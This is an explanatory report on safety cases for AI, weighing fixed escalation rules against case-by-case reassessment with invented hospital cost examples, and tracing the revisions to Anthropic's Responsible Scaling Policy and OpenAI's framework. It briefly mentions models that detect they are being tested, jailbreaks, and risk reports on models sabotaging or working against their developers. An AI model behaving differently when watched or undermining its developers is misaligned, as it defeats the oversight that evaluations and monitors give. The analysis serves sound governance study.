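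Small updates can also matter. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The DeepMind reviewers cite the incident as a warning that validating a product gives little protection if nobody controls later changes.

The result also depends on who does the work. Among the six reviewers, those with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more problems on first reading. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by estimating how much more likely each test result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found this useful for their own thinking, but the probabilities were too subjective to publish. Test results may also be a poor guide to behaviour in use if a model detects signs that it is being tested.

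An organisation can also produce a safety case without learning anything from it. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written documents will make this worse, because they can look coherent even when nobody understands the argument. They propose requiring decision-makers to explain the case, predict the effects of a change and state what they don't understand. When Barrett and colleagues drafted such statements for RobotCorp, people who had worked directly on the analysis found gaps in their own understanding. The team has not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

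### Ways to reduce the work

Under the NHS standards, a manufacturer can prepare one safety case for every hospital that buys the product, so that part of the work is done only once. Each hospital then assesses its own use. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* notes that manufacturers' risk management should be proportionate, which leaves room for a lighter process where the stakes are low.

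Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component, stating the conditions under which its claims hold and the known ways the model can fail. Suppliers of electronic safety components already provide similar manuals under IEC 61508. RobotCorp could not use the DeepMind case this way, because its claims relied on oversight inside Google that customers don't get when they buy the model. The reviewers' own interpretation of "severe" harm, a threshold of $1 billion, would also be far too high for most companies.

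Software can automate some of the updating. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes storing each safety result in a machine-readable record with its evidence and the conditions under which it applies. When developers combine or replace components, the software recalculates the results for the whole system. For example, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair a score of 0.6. The software blocks any release that breaks a policy set in advance.

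So far Zhao has shown this only in a prototype and one case study. The approach should be good at detecting that a test result came from last month's model, but it is unlikely to reveal that patients leave out their herbal remedies unless someone has already added a check for that.

Testing itself can be fairly cheap. AISI's cybersecurity runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so running 70 tasks five times each would cost around $3,500. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. Low run costs and optstop save little of the time people spend deciding what to test and what the results mean.

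Outside review does more to counter the assessor's bias than to reduce the work. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, to counterbalance authors who want to show that it is. They recommend that developers give reviewers the hazard log, the assessment of remaining risk and the conditions that would invalidate the case. Reviewers could then spend more time on the argument and less on guessing what the developer meant.

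An organisation can also save effort by stopping early. In the RobotCorp exercise, the team dropped a line of argument as soon as it found a serious defeater. Because it could not justify deploying the coding agent as first planned, it added controls to the design and asked instead whether the company should pay for more safeguards and evidence, a decision that needs far less proof than deployment.

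## When is a fixed rule cheaper and more predictable than a fresh assessment?

A reassessment takes staff time whenever deployment conditions change. Most of the work on a fixed rule comes once, when someone writes it. Legal scholars have argued over the same trade-off for decades, as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, in their sense, settles the answer in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves someone to work out the answer later. (These standards have nothing to do with technical documents like IEC 61508.)

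The hospital's one-tier increase is a rule. Case-by-case reassessment works like a standard, because "keep every hazard acceptable" gives little guidance until someone assesses the hazards.

### Why rules misfire, and why people keep them

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as largely a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to find the right answer before any case comes up. Standards cost more to use, because both the people who want to comply and the judge who later applies the standard have to work out what it requires. A rule is therefore worth the extra cost of writing it only if enough cases arise. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule they can easily look up than with a standard whose content is decided after they act.

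Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. "Everything goes up one tier" is a simple rule, but the hospital could write a detailed one, with a table listing which hazards move for each kind of change. The detailed rule would take longer to write, but it would still need no fresh analysis when a change happens.

A more detailed rule would give wrong results less often, but it would still give some. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains that a rule is a generalisation, and generalisations have exceptions. A minimum driving age of sixteen lets some reckless drivers onto the road and keeps some careful ones off it. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, allows a bear. The hospital's rule covers too much when it tightens the privacy requirements, which the launch hadn't affected, and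 too little when it adds nothing for a patient in crisis. A change in kind is difficult because even a rule that fits every case its drafters thought of can fail in circumstances they couldn't have imagined.

Schauer calls something a rule only if people follow it even when it gives the wrong answer. If they set it aside whenever they think they can do better, it's a rule of thumb. Following a rule this strictly can be reasonable because the people who would set it aside also make mistakes. Schauer's test is to compare the expected harm from the rule's errors with the expected harm from errors by the actual people who would otherwise decide, and either can be smaller.

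Rules also allocate power, the theme of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Many people would not want police officers to decide whether to bug a suspect without a court order, even if an officer may be right that it would do more good than harm in a particular case. Similarly, the hospital's digital team may be right that its launch deserves an exception, but it may not be the right group to decide because it wants to launch.

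*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) keeps Kaplow's interest in incentives but drops the assumption that people always respond to law as rational-choice theory predicts. Staff who know a rule well may still put off complying with it. Kaplow also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, but a hospital usually knows its own costs better than a regulator does and could exaggerate them in a case-by-case process.

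Kennedy (1976) argued in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* that disputes over the form of law and disputes over its substance are aspects of a single conflict. If so, a developer who asks for clear rules may mainly be hoping for lenient ones.

### The comparison as a formula

Suppose a rule costs F to design. Each change then costs c_r to process under the rule and e_r in errors, which include both the harm the rule fails to prevent and the money it wastes on hazards that haven't grown. Reassessment has no design cost here, but each change costs c_s to analyse and e_s in errors. Over n changes, the totals are:

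fixed rule = F + n(c_r + e_r)

reassessment = n(c_s + e_s)

The rule is cheaper when

n > F / [(c_s + e_s) − (c_r + e_r)]

provided the bracket is positive.

In an invented example, the hospital spends $600,000 on defining its tiers, building the tests for each one and training staff. Under the rule, each change then costs $5,000 to process and an average of $25,000 in errors, or $30,000 in total. Under reassessment, each change costs $50,000 to assess and an average of $10,000 in errors, or $60,000 in total. The rule therefore saves $30,000 per change and recovers the initial $600,000 after 20 changes, when both approaches have cost $1.2 million. It is cheaper from the 21st change onwards.

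If more of the changes are changes in kind and the rule's average error cost rises to $60,000, each change costs $65,000 under the rule. The bracket is then negative, and the rule never becomes cheaper than fresh assessment. With these processing costs, the same is true of any rule whose errors average $55,000 or more, however many changes occur.

The quality of the assessors affects the result about as much. If overworked staff rush their reassessments and e_s rises from $10,000 to $40,000, the original rule breaks even after 10 changes. Comparing a real rule with an ideal assessment therefore unfairly favours assessment.

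The figures also illustrate Kaplow's point about detail. Suppose the elaborate rule costs $900,000 to write and $8,000 to apply, but cuts the average error from $25,000 to $12,000. Application and error then cost $20,000 per change, and the elaborate rule becomes cheaper overall than the simple rule after 30 changes.

Those changes accumulate faster when one rule covers many hospitals. A hospital that writes its own rule and has eight changes a year needs two and a half years to reach 20. A regulator writing one rule for 200 such hospitals sees 1,600 changes a year, so it would break even in under seven weeks even if the rule cost ten times as much.

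The rule also has to last that long. If new models made the hospital's rule obsolete every year, it would save $240,000 between rewrites that might cost as much as $600,000 each. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a proposal for British regulation, suggests stricter requirements for models trained with more computing power, but also calls for a regulator that can adapt the rules so they don't become rigid. Frequent revision should keep errors down, but it means paying part of F each time.

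An average error cost of $25,000 per change could mean moderate waste every time, or one $25 million disaster in a thousand changes. A hospital with eight changes a year couldn't tell from its own records which was true. The formula also adds together costs that fall on different people, since the hospital pays for needless tests and patients are harmed by missed hazards.

### Frontier AI and the case for starting with principles

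Rules are hard to write for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with high-level principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which each company has to interpret for itself. A company can hardly follow this principle without reassessing its systems when their use changes, although a principle is not the same as a reassessment.

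Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation start mostly with principles, that regulators and third parties closely supervise how companies apply them, and that governments urgently build their own expertise. They would write some requirements as rules from the start, and expect regulation to rely more on rules over time.

The advice rests on seven stated assumptions, most of which fit into the formula. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast, and many safety practices are still new, so a rule written today would probably have large errors and not last long. Regulators lack expertise and information, though they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, but their incentives don't match the public interest. This mismatch would raise e_s and is a good reason for the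 close supervision.

The remaining assumption is that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. A large AI company probably can, but a hospital with one safety officer may not be able to, so the same argument could support principles for the developer and a plain rule for the hospital. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

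Governance has since moved roughly as Schuett and colleagues expected. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes a shift from general principles towards more specific rules, evaluations and commitments, including Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and on human-like interaction. This shift doesn't show that the new rules work better. American nuclear regulation, which Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of detailed rules, has become more principle-based over time, so fields don't always adopt more rules as they mature.

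### Predictable for whom?

Developers and the public want to predict different things. The hospital wants to know what the launch will require of it, and a patient wants to know how likely the assistant is to give dangerous advice.

Under a blanket escalation rule, the hospital knows its obligations but not how much risk remains. In the earlier example, moving up one tier cut the assistant's dose errors to 10 per 100,000 answers. The hospital pays the same amount whether patients catch 20% of those errors, leaving 8, or 60%, leaving 4.

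Reassessment can instead make safety more predictable than cost. If the hospital decides that no more than 5 dose errors may get through, it has to keep adding controls until its analysis supports that number. The patient gets a definite level of safety, provided the analysis is right, but the hospital can't know its costs until the work is done. Without a fixed target for acceptable risk, reassessment makes neither safety nor cost very predictable.

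A rule also lets the public check whether it has been followed. Schuett and colleagues point out that assessing compliance with a rule is mostly mechanical, like measuring a car's speed, whereas assessing compliance with a principle requires judgement in each case. A patients' group could find out whether the hospital had applied the higher tier, but it would struggle to tell whether a long hazard analysis was any good. Two hospitals following the same rule would also treat their patients alike, whereas separate teams of assessors might reach different decisions.

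Schauer, who is broadly sympathetic to rules, thinks their defenders often overstate the value of certainty. Knowing exactly what a rule requires does little to help the patient in crisis if the rule misses the hazard, and clear rules can encourage the box-ticking that Schuett and colleagues warn about.

### Tightening first and assessing some changes afterwards

The hospital could also use a rule for most changes and keep its assessors for the rest. On the day of any launch that meets the trigger, every requirement goes up one tier. Staff then answer a short screening question, such as "could this change create a hazard that isn't on our list?" If not, the increase stays in place, as under the blanket rule. If so, the increase is temporary and a reassessment follows. Device, nuclear and aviation regulators already use similar questions.

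Schauer describes something similar in American law, where judges usually follow a rule but take a quick "peek" behind it to check for a strong reason to depart from it. One objection is that nobody can know whether such a reason exists without a full examination. Schauer tentatively replies that a decision-maker can stay open to strong reasons without searching for them. This reply is less reassuring for AI, because a new kind of hazard may not be visible at a glance.

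To compare costs, let q be the share of changes that the question flags. Asking it costs a, and waiting under stricter requirements during a reassessment costs w. Errors among the changes that aren't flagged average e_u. Each change then costs, on average:

c_r + a + q(w + c_s + e_s) + (1 − q)e_u

Suppose the rule's errors cost $10,000 per change for four-fifths of changes and $85,000 per change for the rest, which gives the original average of $25,000. Let a be $1,000 and w be $5,000, let the question cost $30,000 to develop, and assume for now that it flags all the $85,000 changes and no others. The average is then $5,000 + $1,000 + 0.2 × $65,000 + 0.8 × $10,000, or $27,000 per change.

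If the cost of an error in the bad fifth of changes rises to $260,000, the blanket rule's average error cost reaches $60,000, the level at which the rule is never the cheaper option. The combined policy still costs $27,000 because it sends every bad change to the assessors.

| Policy | Design cost | Per change, rule errors average $25,000 | Per change, rule errors average $60,000 | Total for 40 changes |
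|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket escalation rule | $600,000 | $30,000 | $65,000 | $1.8m or $3.2m |
| Reassess every change | None | $60,000 | $60,000 | $2.4m |
| Step-up, then reassess flagged changes | $630,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 | $1.71m |

*Invented figures. The blanket rule has two totals because its errors differ between the two cases.*

With a perfect question, the combined policy beats both alternatives from the 20th change onwards, in either case. Real questions misclassify some changes, and each false alarm adds $55,000 because assessors study a change that the rule would have handled for $10,000 in errors. In the milder case, the combined policy is only $3,000 per change cheaper than the blanket rule, so if about 5% of changes trigger false alarms, the advantage disappears and the hospital might as well keep the blanket rule.

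Missed hazards matter more in the harsher case, where the average cost rises to $46,500 if the question misses half the bad changes. The policy then needs 47 changes to beat reassessing everything. It also saves nothing if cautious staff answer "yes" for about 80% of changes, because each change then costs as much on average as a full reassessment, and the hospital has paid for the rule as well.

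The temporary step-up is therefore most useful when a few changes cause most of the damage and a quick question is enough to identify most of them. An organisation with only a handful of changes would do better to reassess each one, and could still tighten its requirements by hand in the meantime.

### Who has to prove what

Schauer describes an epistemic presumption as one that tells people what to assume while the facts are uncertain. Under a temporary step-up, the hospital assumes from launch day that its hazards have grown, until it has enough evidence that they haven't. Without the step-up, the old requirements stay in force until somebody shows they are too weak.

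If the old requirements stay in force during a reassessment, delay benefits the developer and leaves patients exposed to risk. Applying stricter requirements in the meantime shifts the burden of delay to the developer and gives it a reason to finish. The developer also usually has the test results and usage data, so it can supply the evidence more cheaply than a regulator or a patient could.

The hospital must still decide how strong the presumption should be. Schauer separates uncertainty about facts from how strong a reason must be to override a rule. The hospital might drop a requirement on appointment reminders after one good trial, but ask for both a trial and an outside review before relaxing a control on insulin advice.

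*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that delegate work to AI, deliberately makes human oversight quick to tighten and slow to loosen. Its four tiers measure the AI's autonomy, so a higher tier means less human checking. Bara recommends at least three working cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with low error rates and no critical errors. With two-week cycles, an AI tool would need at least 32 weeks to reach the top tier. A critical error moves it down immediately, and any team member can trigger the move without formal approval. Bara wants this asymmetry because organisations under pressure to deliver tend to delegate more and more work to AI. The numbers are reasoned estimates, and Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field.

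The main argument for automatic tightening is that a fatal dose is irreversible, while the hospital can remove a needless control next month. That argument weakens when strictness does harm. If the stricter tier takes the assistant offline at night, some patients will get no advice, and a few may have needed it. A hospital that counts the assistant's errors but not the harm from missing advice will tighten too readily.

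### How a temporary step-up becomes permanent

"Temporary" measures can accumulate when restrictions are tightened quickly and loosened slowly. If the hospital flags 12 changes a year and has staff to reassess 9, the backlog grows by 3 a year and reaches 15 systems after five years. This is a realistic worry for English hospitals because they already run many digital products without any documented safety assurance.

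Some suppliers will never request a reassessment, because complying with the step-up is cheaper. If the step-up costs $2,000 a month and a reassessment costs $50,000, the supplier needs 25 months to recover the expense, even if the reassessment removes every extra requirement. A supplier that plans to replace the product within two years has no financial reason to request one. Assessors also have little reason to hurry, since people may blame them for lifting a control too early but will rarely notice one that stayed in place too long.

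Besides being overly conservative, the step-up looks more like a finished answer the longer it lasts, even though nobody has yet checked for the new hazard that made the hospital flag the change.

An end date helps only if the hospital decides beforehand what happens when it passes. If the requirements fall back to their old level, the developer gains by stalling, and if they continue, the date has no effect. The hospital could suspend the new use until someone finishes the reassessment, which puts pressure on both the developer and the hospital's managers. But suspension would also cut off patients who rely on the assistant, so a hospital that chooses it needs to reserve the assessors' time before the launch.

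## What have AI companies learned from fixed triggers in their safety frameworks?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried both fixed escalation rules and case-by-case reassessment. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required a set package of safeguards for any model that reached a set level of ability. By July 2026 the company had issued nine versions of the policy and had stopped writing preset packages for future models. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists most of the changes and the reasons Anthropic chose to give for them.

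The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, so it would not apply to a wrong dose at the hospital. But Anthropic ran into problems the hospital could also face. The first was that tests came due before the testers were ready.

### The 2023 rule

Anthropic (2026) described its original policy as a set of if-then commitments when it announced version 3 in February 2026. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company was to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic wrote out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. This difficulty illustrates Kaplow's point that rules require work upfront.

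The rule also required Anthropic to evaluate its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing used in training and how efficiently algorithms use it, so tripling both produces a ninefold rise.

The tests were also meant to leave a sixfold buffer. If a model trained with effective compute C passes, testers expect that the dangerous ability won't appear before 6C. The next test comes at 4C, which leaves some room for error in that estimate. But this works only if testers can predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform.

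In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the policy's safety buffer, relying instead on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Testers had replaced the placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy with better ones, which the policy arguably didn't allow without an amendment.

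Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. In two of them, the late round and the replaced tasks, staff did not follow the rule as written, and Anthropic says this led to better tests.

### What Anthropic loosened in 2024 and 2025

| Version | Fixed part of the rule | What replaced it | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A three-month limit between rounds of testing | A six-month limit, with the fourfold compute trigger kept | Teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
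| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests chosen in advance | An affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold | Preset tests can miss new risks or be too strict |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and survive unaided | A checkpoint that prompts more testing and preparation | That ability, at the level first chosen, didn't call for ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Tests for the next level ready before models reach the current one | A review of every threshold whenever safeguards go up | Thresholds don't fall naturally into levels |
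| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security against most company insiders | An exemption for sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | The relevant threats mostly don't run through them |

Anthropic's autonomy threshold was clearly too conservative, as the company itself recognized. Anthropic says it wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, which was reasonable in 2023. But if a model had crossed the threshold before the 2024 revision, the company would have had to apply a full set of ASL-3 safeguards for an ability that it later decided didn't need them.

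Under the first version of the policy, a model could stay at ASL-2 as long as it triggered none of the preset tests. The second version dropped those tests, and staff instead had to make an affirmative case that the model was still well short of the threshold. This made the policy less predictable but stricter in one respect, because gaps in the evidence now counted against the model.

The change most relevant to blanket escalation also came in October 2024, when Anthropic began to match safeguards to particular abilities instead of broad categories of model in version 2.0 of its safety framework. A model may be close to helping with biological weapons but nowhere near automating research, and a single level for the whole model would tighten the safeguards against both. In March 2025, Anthropic added that the thresholds themselves don't fall naturally into levels.

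Version 2.2 matched one group of controls more closely to the hazard. In the biological scenario behind ASL-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards, is more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the model, so extra security against sophisticated insiders would do little to reduce the hazard. But Anthropic also relaxed ASL-3 in the same month it first had to meet the standard, and an outsider can't tell from the change log how much that influenced the decision.

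### Turning on ASL-3 without proof

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the biological threshold. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed it.

Anthropic describes the difficulty as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a person could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

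Anthropic tightened its safeguards first and studied the question afterwards, much as the hospital would under a temporary step-up. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time called for a follow-up assessment alongside the upgrade to ASL-3, to confirm that the model didn't need even stricter safeguards. Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 safeguards ever since.

This episode is the best evidence for fixed triggers. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. The company credits the policy with pushing it to do this, and found the standard feasible at reasonable cost. Anthropic is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible, because many people have a reason to finish a safeguard when a launch can't go ahead without it.

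A company can list a requirement and still fail to meet it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosures.

Acting on doubt also had an unexpected drawback for Anthropic, which had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and other companies. Safeguards protect users just as well whether Anthropic has proved that a model crossed the threshold or simply can't rule it out, but doubt is a much weaker argument for asking anyone else to act.

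### From lists of controls to Risk Reports

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards. For future models, it calls a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong case that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

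Anthropic reassesses risks case by case on a regular schedule, in Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months. Each report goes through the threats separately, describes the evidence and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify it. Some events, such as the public release of a significantly more capable model, also require an analysis between reports. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy still has triggers, but most of them now lead to an assessment instead of a fixed set of controls.

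At least one threshold depends as much on how a model is deployed as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that are capable enough to carry out sabotage, that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. An unchanged model could cross the threshold if a company gave it more access.

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August, builds a safety case from eight main claims for the risk that a model works against its developers. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". A list of controls wouldn't have recorded that change because it shows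 only whether each control is in place.

The evidence behind such reports has sometimes been thin. The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Two weeks before version 3, the company had conceded that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The outside criticism seems to have had some effect, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

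A fixed reporting schedule can also miss rapid progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year at the normal pace and 81-fold if the pace doubles. At the faster pace, it would grow ninefold in six months. The 2023 rule called for new tests after a fourfold rise, so reports six months apart could allow more than twice that growth between them. The extra analyses between reports should catch some of this growth, provided that someone judges a new model to be "significantly" more capable.

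### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

One threshold in version 3, for automated AI research, still includes a number. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers it met if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

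Anthropic clarified or revised this definition twice in five months. In April it explained that it meant the pace of AI progress, after readers pointed out that the wording could also refer to researchers' productivity. In July it considered a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools keep it at that old rate. The tools have then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which it acknowledged "has proven difficult to operationalize".

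The August report then put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower, but it considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

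In Anthropic's example, a factor of 2 means 81-fold growth a year and a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic did appear to have crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

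The public can do little to settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible concern, and the evidence that would show whether AI is accelerating research may well also help competitors accelerate theirs.

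### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and disclosed the news in its filings to the US securities regulator. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner reports. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

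One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (its report on the new model's safety tests) that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than a single model. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could meet the narrower condition of taking over AI research completely.

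Acting on a forecast makes sense here because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the measurement will always act late. The sixfold buffer of 2023 was an earlier attempt to solve the same problem. But a forecast is even harder to check than a test result, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

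It is less clear what the determination requires. At this threshold Anthropic plans ambitious research into security, complete logs of its critical AI development work, which AI will search for suspicious behaviour, and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It also plans to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for them. Anthropic had done much of this last item before the trigger went off. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal for its chemical and biological classifiers on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date.

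Some of the firmer duties apply to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models it concludes have crossed this threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, an independent party must review the full text. But Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expectations and declined to say that its newest model had met it, so it is uncertain whether any existing model counts as highly capable. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

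Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page. The latest entry was the August report, and version 3.4 was still the newest policy listed. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a policy update to preserve human control and had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight.

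On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The policy did not set the length of the delay, and a reader of version 3.4 could not have predicted it.

### How OpenAI handles the same problem

OpenAI adopted a broadly similar framework within a few months of Anthropic's first policy and ran into the same ambiguity. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having "High" biological capability and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies thus treated a threshold as crossed when they couldn't rule out that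 it had been.

OpenAI has since moved towards written arguments as well. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases that list the conditions under which their justification no longer holds. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not list such conditions, so its reviewers could not tell how long the conclusion would hold.

OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. A change in who will use the model triggers each review, regardless of the model's test scores. This is easier to apply than a capability threshold because it is usually clear whether employees have started using a model, while people may disagree about whether it can help make a weapon. The hospital could do the same, with one review before clinicians use the assistant and another before patients do. OpenAI's scheme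 is too new for anyone to know how often a review will stop a model from moving to the next stage.

### The argument over dropped commitments

Anthropic's original policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, which the company replaced with more flexible responses. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

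Critics argue that this defeats the purpose of making a commitment. The newsletter *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that the company's reasoning was sound and that nobody lied, but finds it worrying that the strongest safety commitment in the field was dropped once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the month of the revision. Schauer's distinction fits this complaint, since a rule that a company drops when following it becomes a disadvantage was only a rule of thumb.

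Anthropic replies first that the thresholds are ambiguous. A commitment to stop at a threshold is worth less if nobody can tell when it has been reached, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to interpret the evidence in its own favor. Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The company considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

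The ambiguity argument is the weaker of the two. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 without being sure that it had to, which shows that a company can handle ambiguity by acting early. This makes a fixed rule overly cautious, because the company must sometimes act when it didn't need to, but the company can still follow it. The competitive argument is harder to dismiss because a single company may be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If no company can meet a rule's requirements, following the rule means stopping, and whether one company should stop depends on what its rivals would then do.

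Anthropic notes that the situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". It removed its commitment to pause before that commitment had ever forced it to stop, so the policy's history can't show whether a unilateral pause would have backfired.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, offers a different defence. It argues that people who thought the company had bound itself were mistaken, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said specifically that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. This is a fair reading of the policy, but it concedes much of the critics' case, because outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that the company can rewrite.

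The new policy keeps some conditional commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither condition covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race in which one rival is careless. Anthropic could still pause in that case, but the policy doesn't require it to.

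Flexibility also makes individual decisions harder to challenge. In tests of Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model to plan work on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model did not reach the company's second biological threshold, which covers replacing scarce experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz calls such judgements "a function of vibes" but thinks most of them turn out well, except the one on automated research.

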